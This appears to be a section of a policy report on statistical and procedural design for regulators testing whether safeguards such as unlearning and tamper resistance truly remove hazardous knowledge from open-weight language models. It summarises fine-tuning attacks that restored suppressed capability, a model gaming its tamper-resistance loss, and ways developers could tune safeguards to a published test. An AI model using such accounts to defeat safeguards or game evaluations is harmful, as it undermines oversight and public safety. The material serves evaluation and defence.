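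### Why "no significant difference" is a bad rule

If a regulator judges the absence claim by passing any model whose score does not differ significantly from the reference model's, less precise tests are easier to pass, so a developer would want the smallest test available. With 100 questions, a model that scores 50% passes against a reference that scores 38%, because the 12-point gap is less than twice its standard error of 7 points. With 10,000 questions, a gap of 1.4 points is significant, so a model that nearly matches the reference fails.

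Published work shows both halves of the problem. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically detectable gaps between the two languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10 points its designers had decided to tolerate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a predeclared limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

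Drug regulators met this problem when companies wanted to show that a new medicine was not much worse than an old one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US medicines regulator, starts from the assumption that the new drug *is* worse by at least a margin M. The company has to produce data that rule this out. Applied to a recovery test, the two hypotheses are:

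- starting assumption: the true excess recovery is M or more;
- what the developer must show: the true excess recovery is less than M.

The model passes if the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below M. A model whose true excess recovery equals M then has a 5% chance of passing, and a worse model has a smaller chance. A small test has a large standard error, which makes passing harder under this rule, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. The FDA normally uses a stricter multiplier of 1.96, which halves the 5% chance to 2.5%.

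This is a one-sided, non-inferiority test. An equivalence test would also require that the tested model not fall more than M *below* the reference. The one-sided test is enough for a pass because learning the subject unusually slowly is not dangerous in itself. But slow learning can mean that unlearning is masking retained knowledge, so a gap below −M should trigger the extra control with a treated copy of the reference model.

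### How many questions and runs

Suppose both models score near 40% on 1,000 questions and the margin is 5 points. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 2.2 points.

Multiplying by 1.645 gives 3.6 points, so the observed gap has to be under 1.4 points. The 2-point gap in the earlier example would fail, even though it is well below the margin.

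That calculation assumes that repeating the fine-tuning would give the same score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points and each model gets five runs, the variance of the gap grows by 2 × 3² / 5. The standard error rises to 2.9 points, and the observed gap has to be under about 0.2 points to pass. A model whose true score equals its reference's would then pass only 53% of the time.

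Pairing helps. Both models answer the same questions, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because some questions are easy or hard for both. In Singh's version of the formula, the variance of the gap depends only on *d*, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other wrong:

SE² = d / n + 2σ² / r.

Here *n* is the number of questions, σ the standard deviation between runs and *r* the number of runs per model. The second term is added for the recovery test. Two unrelated models that each score 40% would disagree on 48% of questions, and the formula then gives the same result as scoring them separately. Singh found that compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 12% of questions, but that figure is too low to assume for a recovery test. A model that scores 40% on a four-choice test knows roughly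 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Even if both models know the same 20%, independent guessing makes them disagree on about 30% of questions.

| Questions | Runs per model | Scoring | Largest gap that passes | Chance that an identical model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One, no variation between runs | Separate | 1.4 points | 74% |
| 1,000 | One, no variation between runs | Paired | 2.2 points | 89% |
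| 1,000 | 5 | Separate | 0.2 points | 53% |
| 1,000 | 5 | Paired | 0.8 points | 62% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Paired | 1.8 points | 81% |
| 4,000 | 20 | Paired | 2.9 points | 99% |

The table assumes a 5-point margin, a 5% error rate, 30% disagreement for paired scoring and, for repeated runs, a standard deviation of 3 points that the tester knows from earlier trials. Estimating the standard deviation from five runs would require a wider allowance. The figures are somewhat pessimistic for repeated runs, because averaging over runs also removes part of the luck in guessing.

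The five reruns suggested for the hyperparameter search are therefore enough only when runs agree closely. With 1,000 paired questions, an identical model has at least an 80% chance of passing if the standard deviation across runs is below about 1.6 points. Above that, the standard should require more runs. This is expensive for large budgets, since each extra run costs as much as the first.

More runs can't replace more questions, however. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and points out that repeating an evaluation on the same questions reveals only the noise in the answers. Five reruns could agree to within half a point and still mislead if the 1,000 questions suited one model. With the 157 questions that Deeb and Roger used for scoring, no model could pass a 5-point margin by separate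 scoring, even with an observed gap of zero, because passing requires at least about 520 questions.

Questions also have to be independent. In one reading benchmark that Miller examined, 9,622 questions covered only 588 passages, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. Hazardous-knowledge questions often come in similar groups too, with several per paper or organism. The tester should compute the standard error by group, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test that does so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true error in the first row of the table were twice the calculated one, no gap would be small enough to pass.

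One easy improvement is to record the probability that the model assigns to the correct option instead of whether it picked that option. A model that assigns equal probability to four options then scores 0.25 on every question, rather than 0 or 1 by chance. In Miller's idealised example, this removes two-thirds of the variance. The method works only when the model answers directly, because a model that reasons in writing first has no single probability to record.

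### Showing that the test could have failed

If the fine-tuning is too weak to teach either model anything, the gap between them is close to zero and the tested model passes the non-inferiority test. A larger sample does not fix this problem. Schumi and Wittes (2011) warn in *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials in medicine, that such trials "tend to reward the careless".

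The FDA asks whether the trial could have detected a difference if one existed, a property called assay sensitivity. Medical researchers usually have to infer this from earlier trials, since giving patients a placebo may be unethical, but a recovery test can measure it directly. The tester takes the unfiltered twin, applies an unlearning method known to fail, such as RMU, and then applies the same fine-tuning. If this positive control does not show excess recovery clearly above the margin, the test was too weak to justify passing any model.

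*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds the opposite check, comparing two samples from the same model. For a recovery test, the tester would split the reference model's runs into two groups and treat one group as the tested model. If the gap between the groups often exceeds what the standard error allows, the error calculation is wrong.

### Choosing the margin

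*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a handbook for engineers, advises setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on a meaningful quantity rather than a round number. For a recovery test, the natural basis is the gap between the unfiltered twin and the reference model after the same fine-tuning, which is the gap a model would show if it had kept the entire capability. In medicine, the FDA calls the corresponding quantity M₁ and does not allow a larger margin. The margin it applies, M₂, is usually a fraction of M₁.

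In the example, the twin scores 60% and the reference 38%, so M₁ is 22 points and a 5-point margin allows 23% of the capability. The FDA's usual caution would lower the margin slightly, because with 1,000 questions the data are compatible with an M₁ as low as 17.7 points, and a quarter of that is 4.4 points.

A fixed margin can fail for weak models. If a small twin scores 30% and its reference 26%, a model that kept all of the capability would have only 4 points of excess recovery and could pass a 5-point margin. The same happens at very large budgets, where the reference model scores about as high as the twin. A regulator should therefore define the margin as a share of M₁, perhaps a quarter, and apply it only at budgets where the twin still scores well above the reference.

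The margin has to be at least as wide as the variation between pretraining seeds. Narrower margins also require more questions. Without variation between runs, about 740 paired questions give an identical model an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. Halving the margin quadruples that number to nearly 3,000. If the smallest margin the test can support is larger than the risk the regulator will accept, the test can't determine whether the claim is true, and widening the margin to get a verdict would only hide this.

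The reference must also stay the same kind of model over time. Otherwise, small differences can add up, as they can across open releases under the added-risk claim. Schumi and Wittes describe the same problem in medicine, where the newest drug may be no better than a placebo. If a regulator accepted last year's passing model as this year's reference, a 5-point margin could allow up to 15 points of hazardous knowledge to remain after three generations.

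### Unequal starting scores

Excess recovery compares final scores, but many papers report the rise from the starting score to the final score. These two measures can rank safeguards in opposite orders. In the cybersecurity tests of *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the score for RMU with CIR and MCU rose 11.6 points, from 31.7% to 43.3%, while the score for MLP breaking with CIR alone rose 17.0 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%. RMU with CIR and MCU therefore looks better by the rise but worse by the final score.

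The paper acknowledges that rises in score are hard to interpret when starting scores differ. The researchers therefore saved the model after every epoch of unlearning, ran the relearning test on each saved version and compared pairs with nearly equal starting scores. On cybersecurity, scores rose from about 24% to 38.9% with MLP breaking and CIR, but only to 32.6% when MCU was added. On biology, they rose from about 23% to 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. MCU's advantage therefore doesn't come from a different starting point, but its size is uncertain because the final scores are based on only about 41 and 29 questions, a fifth of sets of 203 and 144.

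A regulator has one submitted model and doesn't need matched versions of it. It should base the verdict on scores after the recovery attempt, because a misuser benefits from what the model can do then, whatever its starting score. A rule based on the increase in score would also fail some models for starting too low. For example, a model that scores 20% on a four-choice test is below the 25% guessing rate, and rising to 25% recovers no usable knowledge.

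### Several domains at once

A developer may claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest averaging the integral across domains, which suits a general profile but not a pass/fail decision. If excess recovery is 0, 0 and 12 points in the three domains, the average is 4, and the model would pass a 5-point margin despite a serious failure in one domain.

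The model should have to pass in every domain separately. This doesn't require a stricter error rate, because a model with a suppressed capability in biology still has at most a 5% chance of passing the biology test. However, it makes honest developers' models more likely to fail. A harmless model with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests passes all three only 51% of the time. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 1,160 paired questions per domain instead of 740.

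Declaring a developer's claim false, by contrast, requires a correction for multiple tests, because with three tests at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false accusation can reach 14%. One such correction is Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with a third of the error rate, the next with half and the largest with the full rate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies the correction to every comparison the tester ran, so testers can't weaken it by leaving some out.

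### A third verdict, and retests

These rules leave room for three verdicts. The tester calculates a range of 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed gap.

| Where the range lies | Verdict | Observed gap, 1,000 paired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below the margin | Pass | Under 2.2 points |
| Across the margin | Not determined | 2.2 to 7.8 points |
| Entirely above the margin | Fail | Over 7.8 points |

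The figures again assume a 5-point margin and no variation between runs. The middle band is wide, and if the standard had no name for it, laboratories would feel pressure to call such results passes or failures. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem. It compared unlearned models with their originals on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.1. On one measure of Dutch narrative voice, the scores were 1.0 and 0.979, but the test did not establish equivalence. The paper describes equivalence as rejected, but with a gap of only 0.021, the sample was probably too small to decide.

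"Not determined" should mean that the developer has not yet proved the claim, so a release that depends on it has to wait. It should not count as a finding that the claim was false. The same three verdicts work for a ceiling. With 1,000 questions and a ceiling of 35%, a model passes below about 32.5% and fails above about 37.5%, so the model at 40% in the example clearly fails.

Retests need limits, because a model whose excess recovery equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A regulator can prevent this buildup by giving each model a total error allowance of 5% and using half of what is left on each analysis, so the first gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. With 1,000 paired questions, the largest gap that passes would be 1.6 points on the first analysis, 1.1 on the second and 0.7 on the third. A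 developer can offset these stricter thresholds by paying for a larger test.

Four more rules follow:

- After "not determined", the tester adds new questions and runs to the old ones and analyses them together, so that an unlucky first result still counts.
- After a failure, the developer has to change the model before submitting it again, and the tester uses fresh questions. A new allowance starts only if the developer has retrained the model or replaced the safeguard, because a trivial change would otherwise buy another draw.
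- If a laboratory made a mistake, someone who has not seen the scores decides whether to void the test.
- The public record lists every attempt, including those that failed.

### From a score to real harm

Every pass criterion is limited by what the test questions measure. A score of 35% on four-choice questions means that the model knows about 13% of the answers and guesses the rest, and a score of 40% means that it knows about 20%. Nothing in the WMDP benchmark shows that somewhere between those scores a model's help starts to make a person dangerous. A regulator that sets a ceiling should explain how it chose the number. It could use the score of a model that has been public for years without known misuse, or a trial that measures how much models with different scores help novices with a harmless laboratory task. Both are weak evidence, since misuse may go unnoticed and a harmless task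 may be easier than a harmful one.

Whether a model stays under a ceiling also depends on how the tester extracts its answers. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%. Excess recovery is less sensitive to this choice because a strict extraction rule usually lowers both models' scores. To use it, the regulator also doesn't need to know which score is dangerous, but does need to know that the questions cover the hazardous knowledge.

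But an average can hide which knowledge survived. With a 5-point margin, a model can pass while knowing the answers to about 67 more of 1,000 questions than its reference, because the reference would guess some of those correctly. Those questions could be scattered trivia or every question on one critical technique. Even models with equal averages can differ on many questions. Singh compared two compressed versions of a model whose scores differed by 0.6 points, and on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to judging unlearned models by whether their average accuracy matches a retrained model's.

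The tester should therefore list the questions that the tested model answers correctly in most runs but the reference model answers correctly in only a few, and have specialists review them. Specialists should also mark the most consequential questions before the test, so that the regulator can apply a separate margin to that group. That group needs at least several hundred questions, or the result for it will almost always be "not determined".

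## Making the test hard to game

Once a regulator publishes a recovery test, developers can run it themselves and find weak safeguards before release. But they can also keep adjusting a safeguard until the model passes, and end up with a model that resists the published fine-tuning run and little else. Even a team that isn't trying to cheat fits its safeguard to the test if it tries ten versions and keeps the one with the best score.

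### Tuning a safeguard against a known test

*TamperBench* measured the effect on two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. For each of three 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers used 40 trials to find the weakened fine-tuning run, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, that did the most damage to the undefended model. They tuned each defence's settings against that run alone, then searched again for the best attack on the defended model, both within the weakened limits and at full strength.

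Tuning Booster on Qwen3-8B cut the harmfulness score on the weakened test from 0.56 to 0.07. Scores on other models fell less, from 0.56 to 0.41 with Booster and from 0.39 to 0.22 with TAR. On the full-strength test, every defended model scored at least 0.82, tuned or not. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases, so a model could have looked both safer and more capable to a regulator who used only the weakened test.

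The tuned Booster survived a fresh search within the weakened limits, so it had adapted to the whole range of weak runs, not just the one it was tuned for. Only a stronger test exposed it, and keeping the exact settings secret would not have done so.

### What happened to TAR

TamperBench's experiment was about refusals. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, shows a similar pattern with hazardous knowledge, and it trains against a test by design. In each round, the training program simulates a misuser by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures the result, and changes the original weights so that the same run would achieve less. It minimises

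λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is high when the attack succeeds, and L_retain is high when the model loses general ability. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two terms, and E is the average over the simulated attacks.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) found that a model can game some choices of L_TR, the loss used to train it to resist tampering. An earlier formula rewarded the model for raising the simulated misuser's error. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the error stayed low later in the run. The team replaced the formula and tested the resulting model against 26 fine-tuning runs.

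After fine-tuning, the TAR model answered an average of 35% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, against 65% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. Its general knowledge score was 55%, against 67% for the undefended model. TAR's biology score stayed at 30% or below in 18 of the 26 runs, but it reached at least 60% in four, including one at 68%, which is the run a misuser would choose.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to which attacks are used in training, and they show that developers can patch particular weaknesses. Such patching is a sensible way to improve a safeguard, but if the test is fixed and published, a developer can pass without making the model much safer by patching only the weaknesses the test covers.

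The first version of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that 20 of the 28 were the same kind of run on the same data with different settings. They repeated three of the original 1,000-step runs five times each with different random seeds. The developers had reported no recovery in two of these runs and recovery to about 45% in the third. In the repeats, the highest result for each of the three was above 60%.

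An ordinary change to the training settings made recovery much more consistent. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had worked mainly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. The model also regained much of its score after training on biology text it was supposed to retain, so the capability had only been suppressed.

The preprint, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), confirms that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. In five repeats, the safeguard held for about 500 steps and then became erratic. The developers retrained the model after Qi and colleagues found that changing only the question format could raise the first version's score from about 25% to over 45%. The published paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

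### Who should run the test

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) documents the gap that TamperBench cites between developers' claims and outside test results. TamperBench gives both figures in steps, but *Open Technical Problems* gives the claims in examples (thousands or tens of thousands) and the outside results in steps (several hundred).

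At 32 examples per step, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples, so the two figures might agree. TAR is better evidence of a gap because both sides counted steps. Its developers first claimed that it withstood 5,000 steps, but outsiders restored most of the knowledge within 1,000.

Developers also choose which results to emphasize. *Representation Noising* (2024) presents another defence, RepNoise, and reports in an appendix that a stronger attack defeated it. The team left this attack out of the main results to show settings where other methods succeeded. It disclosed the choice, but anyone who read only the main table would have overestimated the defence.

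The verdict should therefore come from someone other than the developer. The developer can run the public test before submission, as it would anyway, and hand over every result. The regulator then chooses a laboratory to repeat that test and run others. If the developer could choose the laboratory, it would have a reason to pick one that rarely fails anyone, so the developer should pay the regulator, which should assign the work.

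Outside testers also have an incentive to break a safeguard, because success is more likely than failure to give them a publishable paper. A laboratory could also restore a capability by teaching it to the model, so it has to give the reference model the same training.

### Models built to collapse

Some safeguards make a model lose its general ability when someone fine-tunes it on harmful text. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe one called SEAM. A gradient is the direction in which a change of weights raises the error fastest. If *g*h is the gradient on harmful text and *g*o the gradient on ordinary text, SEAM's training pushes

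cos(*g*h, *g*o)

towards −1, the value at which the two point in opposite directions. Each step that improves the model on harmful text then makes it worse on ordinary text.

Before any attack, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, close to the unprotected model's 51.6%. After the harshest of five fine-tuning runs, it scored below 30%, near guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised only if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%. A model that loses its general abilities therefore counts as a success for the safeguard, and by this rule none of the attacks in their main comparison worked. In a separate experiment with kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on, one run left the model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which would count as a narrow failure of the safeguard under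 the same rule.

The rule makes some sense, because a misuser has little use for a broken model. But a model that collapses under one set of settings may not collapse under others. A competent misuser would pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's general ability, and Wang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. *TamperBench* tested a similar defence, SDD. On two models, the average harmfulness score with SDD after malicious fine-tuning was within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

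Whether collapse should count as a pass depends on the claim and on what happens to the reference model under the same training.

| What happens | Absence claim | Cost claim |
|---|---|---|
| The capability returns, then the model collapses | Judge the checkpoint before the collapse | Fail, if that checkpoint met the utility floor |
| The tested and reference models both collapse | No result, because the settings were too harsh | A failed attempt, so the search continues |
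| Only the tested model collapses, in some trials | No result from those trials | A failed attempt, so the search continues |
| Only the tested model collapses, in every trial that could teach the subject | Not determined | Pass, if testers who adapt their methods also fail |

The first row matters because a misuser can stop early. If a model reaches 50% on the hazardous questions at step 100 and collapses by step 500, the misuser will keep the version from step 100. A tester who scores only the end of the run would miss the 50% result.

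If the tested model collapses but the reference model does not, something in the tested model caused the collapse, but the test does not show whether the capability is absent. The regulator can then ask to test a copy from before the developer added the self-destructive safeguard. A developer who filtered out the hazardous data should have no reason to object.

### Swapped weights and convenient references

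A developer could submit a model with a heavy safeguard that ruins its general ability, then release a version with a lighter one. The public TAR model, for example, did so badly on TamperBench's general questions that nobody would choose to release it as a product. The tester should therefore run the developer's advertised benchmarks on the submitted weights. The utility floor should also be set relative to the advertised scores, because a floor 10% below an already ruined model's scores excludes very little.

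For open-weight models, a cryptographic fingerprint catches most swaps. The laboratory computes it from the submitted files, the regulator publishes it with the verdict, and anyone who downloads the model can check for a match. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so ordinary variants, such as copies that store each weight less precisely to save memory, won't match either. Those variants need at least a short test of their own. Che and colleagues cite research showing that reduced precision can undermine unlearning.

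Methods less strict than the exact fingerprint can trace a modified copy of a model. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks built into the weights and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. The UK AI Security Institute considers such methods useful but warns that people can get around them with some effort. They can support an investigation, but release still depends on the exact fingerprint.

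Outsiders can't fingerprint a closed model, because they never see its weights. The regulator can keep a sealed copy of the model it tested and occasionally compare that copy's answers with the public service's answers to the same questions. Closed models change often, so the rules must also state which updates require a new test.

A reference model that learns everything unusually fast would also make the excess recovery look small. A tester can check for this by giving both models the same training on a harmless subject that neither has seen. Suppose the reference model gains 12 points and the tested model gains 7. The reference then learns faster in general, and the excess recovery measured on the hazardous subject is probably a few points too low. The regulator should reject the reference if the difference in gains is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

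The tests of independence could also expose a developer who applies unlearning to a finished model and presents the result as a reference that never saw the data. They work only if the reference was supposed to be trained separately. A reference built from a planned checkpoint shares much of its training history with the tested model, so a test would find them related even if the developer was honest. The regulator then has to rely on training records. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs of training that could make such records harder to forge.

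### Countermeasures and their costs

Undisclosed fine-tuning data prevents a developer from preparing for particular documents, but it may do little against safeguards that work across many kinds of text. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted some runs on unseen data, and SEAM mostly held up on unfamiliar kinds of harm. Changing the settings and repeating runs revealed TAR's weaknesses more clearly than new text did. Keeping the data secret also means the developer can't check whether the texts contain answers to the scoring questions, so someone independent has to.

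The regulator can draw the settings at random from published ranges, but this works only if the ranges are wide, as the tuned Booster showed. The regulator should pick the seed for the 60 random trials only after the developer has deposited the weights. A developer who knew the 60 settings in advance could make the model resist those and leave it vulnerable to others.

Random draws also make the result depend partly on luck. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, models defended with RepNoise had harmfulness scores of about 16, 44 and 37 on three random seeds under otherwise identical conditions. A regulator that drew only one seed could have judged the defence good or poor, depending on the seed. The test needs many draws, and developers have to accept that no two models will face exactly the same ones.

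In a free-choice round, the laboratory gets a fixed amount of computation and expert time to study the safeguard and attack it in any way the standard allows, including ways that no list of settings can cover. Qi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs to be tested with attacks designed for the particular defence. They found a more reliable attack on TAR by examining how the defence affected training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked models protected by TAR and SEAM with methods other than fine-tuning and raised the share of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

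Twenty extra trials at 10 exaFLOPs each cost about $660 at the prices used earlier. Skilled staff cost far more, and the outcome depends on how good they are. A free-choice round should therefore be able to turn a pass into a fail, but a round that finds nothing should add only modest confidence. A fail should count only if a second laboratory can get the same result by following the written method, and if the reference model gains much less from the same treatment.

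A regulator with secret tests could also treat developers unfairly, for example by choosing harsher settings for a company it dislikes. Sealed commitments prevent this. Before receiving the weights, the regulator writes down the undisclosed choices and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the document. If the regulator will draw the seed later, the document names a public source of random numbers and the date of the draw. After the verdict, the regulator reveals whatever is safe to reveal, and the developer checks it against the fingerprint. The document should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess a short list of settings by computing the fingerprint of every likely combination. Revealed choices can't be reused, so the next model needs new ones.

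Retests after release are the hardest countermeasure to train for because they can use methods invented after the developer submitted the model. They can't undo an open-weight release, but they can prompt the developer to stop offering the download, which the UK AI Security Institute says can slow a model's spread. The regulator can also use them to see which public tests have become too easy. A failure against a later method should affect what the developer has to do next and how strict the next test is, but the regulator should penalize only developers who hid something.

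### A public part and an undisclosed part

All these measures conflict somewhat with legal certainty. A developer who has spent millions on a model needs to know what the model must achieve, and a court reviewing a refusal needs to see the reasons. A completely public test meets both needs but is easy to train for. If the test is entirely secret, a developer can't prepare honestly or challenge a mistake.

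Qi and colleagues mention a workable precedent in the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The manufacturer knows the tools and the time, but can't pass by blocking one sequence of moves. A recovery test can likewise disclose the tester's tools and time limit without specifying the exact sequence of steps.

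| Published in advance | Revealed after the verdict | Kept confidential |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, the budget and the pass criterion | The random seed and the settings it produced | Hazardous training text |
| The search space and the kinds of modification allowed | The scores from every trial | Scoring questions |
| The amount, format and mixture of the data | The kind of method that succeeded in a free-choice round | Working instructions from that round |

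Instructions that succeed in recovering a capability have to stay confidential even when the model fails the test and is never released, because the same method may work on a similar model that people have already downloaded.

If a model passes the public part and fails the undisclosed one, its developer may have trained it for the test, or the undisclosed part may be harder. Older models, whose developers could not have prepared for either part, can help distinguish these explanations. If older models recover about one point more on the undisclosed part than on the public part, and the new model recovers nine points more, difficulty alone doesn't explain the new model's gap.

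Requiring a full statistical pass on both parts would fail more honest developers, as testing several domains does. Instead, the public part can be used to screen out only clear failures, and the formal verdict can depend on the undisclosed part. On appeal, an independent expert bound by confidentiality should see the texts, the questions and the complete record, and be able to order a repeat test at another laboratory.

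## Getting the same verdict from different laboratories

A repeat test on appeal helps only if two competent laboratories would normally reach the same verdict. A test is *repeatable* if one laboratory gets about the same result when it tests the same model again with the same staff, equipment and software. It is *reproducible* if different laboratories get about the same result. A repeatable and reproducible result can still be wrong, because laboratories that use the same faulty program will get the same wrong result.

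### The retests of RepNoise and TAR

The most detailed evidence comes from retests of RepNoise and TAR that Qi and colleagues first published in December 2024. They used the developers' released models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and changed small details of the test.

RepNoise's developers presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order and always used the model's most probable answer. This made their test perfectly repeatable, but it measured only one of many possible runs. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each test five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR's published results also came from the favourable end of a wide range.

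TAR's software was supposed to shuffle the data, but a library function could restore a fixed order and replace the tester's random seed. A laboratory that entered five different seeds might therefore have done the same run five times and reported excellent repeatability.

The researchers then switched to a widely used training program from the company Hugging Face. It undid RepNoise more fully and more consistently, and usually gave steadier results on TAR. One difference was that the new program counted only prediction errors on the answer, while RepNoise's original program also counted errors on the prompt and on padding, the filler that brings examples to equal length. The researchers also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test items appeared in its training data.

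Changing only the learning rate schedule made recovery from TAR more consistent. With either schedule, the run took about 0.9 exaFLOPs and cost about $3.

The scoring method affected results even before any fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions when the tester takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer. The start token is a marker that some models expect at the beginning of every text.

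| Prompt | Undefended model | First TAR version | Retrained TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain question, start token | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format, start token | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

With a ceiling of 35%, one laboratory would have passed the first TAR version and another would have failed it because of a single token. The chat format also lowered the undefended model's score by up to 23 points, probably because the model began its answers with a sentence instead of a letter. The first TAR version's score of over 45%, mentioned earlier, also came from the chat format, but people or another language model read the full answers.

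The retrained version no longer had this weakness on hazardous questions, but its general ability now depended on the start token. It solved 21.1% of programming problems without the token and none with it, while the undefended model solved about 55% either way. Two laboratories that handled the token differently could therefore disagree about whether the same model met the utility floor.

Later work supports the main warning. *TamperBench* found no defence that withstood full-strength fine-tuning while preserving general ability. In a 2026 study, RepNoise's results still varied widely between seeds. The exact figures come from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and may not apply to current ones. But the data order, training program and prompt format are part of every fine-tuning run, so each can still change a verdict.

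### Rebuilding published defences

*TamperBench* includes its own versions of seven defences. Before using them, the team checked whether each had roughly the effect its developers had reported. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1.

| Defence | How the team built it | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | From the published algorithm | Harmfulness after fine-tuning fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
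| CRL | Own version | An automated prompt attack succeeded 5% of the time instead of 15% |
| CTRL | 5 passes through the data instead of 50 | Harmfulness fell from 0.58 to 0.37, but exam scores collapsed |
| SDD | 40 times the published learning rate | An effect appeared, but the figures did not match exactly |
| T-Vaccine | Mostly the original code | 7% harmful answers, against 15% in the original paper |
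| TAR | The original code | Harmfulness fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |
| RSN-Tune | Own version, then the original code | No effect with either |

The failure with RSN-Tune's original code could mean that the effect depends on an unstated detail, or that the first result was a fluke. CTRL and SDD worked only after the team changed the published settings. A defence's name can also be ambiguous. The T-Vaccine software includes a method called TAR that simulates a misuser with one training step, while the original uses 64.

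Reproducing a published effect doesn't show that a safeguard works. Booster passed its check but did little against full-strength fine-tuning.

A regulator avoids most of this trouble by testing the weights the developer submits. It still needs the safeguard's code to make the treated copy of the reference model, which is used to tell suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. The developer should therefore supply the code with every program needed to run it, and the laboratory should confirm before testing that this package reproduces the submitted safeguard.

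### What to fix and what to vary

The standard should fix details that affect only how a laboratory measures, and require laboratories to vary those that someone misusing the model could easily change. If every laboratory used the same seed and prompt, their results might agree closely because they had all repeated the same run, which happened to fail.

| Detail | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Training software | One named version for the search, and a second, independent program for some of the reruns |
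| Loss | A written rule on which tokens count, with padding excluded |
| Numerical precision | One format for training and one for scoring, such as the 16-bit format TamperBench trains in |
| Seeds and data order | Several seeds, with a fingerprint of the order each run actually used |
| Prompt format | A fixed list that includes plain and chat formats, each with and without the start token |
| Answer sampling | Temperature and every other sampling setting, fixed together |
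| Scoring | One rule for reading answers, with a named version of any model that acts as a judge |

The second training program guards against a fault that all laboratories share. If it recovers much more capability than the first, the laboratory should look for the cause before giving a verdict. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical runs, because different processors can round the same sums slightly differently and the errors build up over a long run.

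The laboratory can choose the best prompt format for each model on the selection questions and use it on the fresh ones, as it does with hyperparameters. Every laboratory then chooses from the same list of formats, and a safeguard can't pass by disrupting only one of them.

The choice of judge can affect whether a test finds a difference between models. *TamperBench* scored harmful answers with a general-purpose language model that followed written criteria, and again with a small model trained to imitate those scores. The first judge gave the undefended Llama model and the CRL version the same average, 0.85. The second gave them 0.76 and 0.70 respectively, so CRL seemed to help a little. Where a test needs a judge, the regulator should choose one whose weights it can store, because a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

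### Control models

A control model is one whose correct verdict the regulator already knows. A laboratory needs at least two. The *hiding control*, like the positive control described earlier, has a suppressed capability that the test must detect. The *lacking control* never learned the capability, so the test must pass that model.

The circuit-broken model from O'Brien and colleagues' study can serve as a hiding control, and a strictly filtered model from the same study can serve as a lacking control. The lacking control has to be a different model from the reference, ideally trained from a different seed, or the laboratory would be comparing a model with itself.

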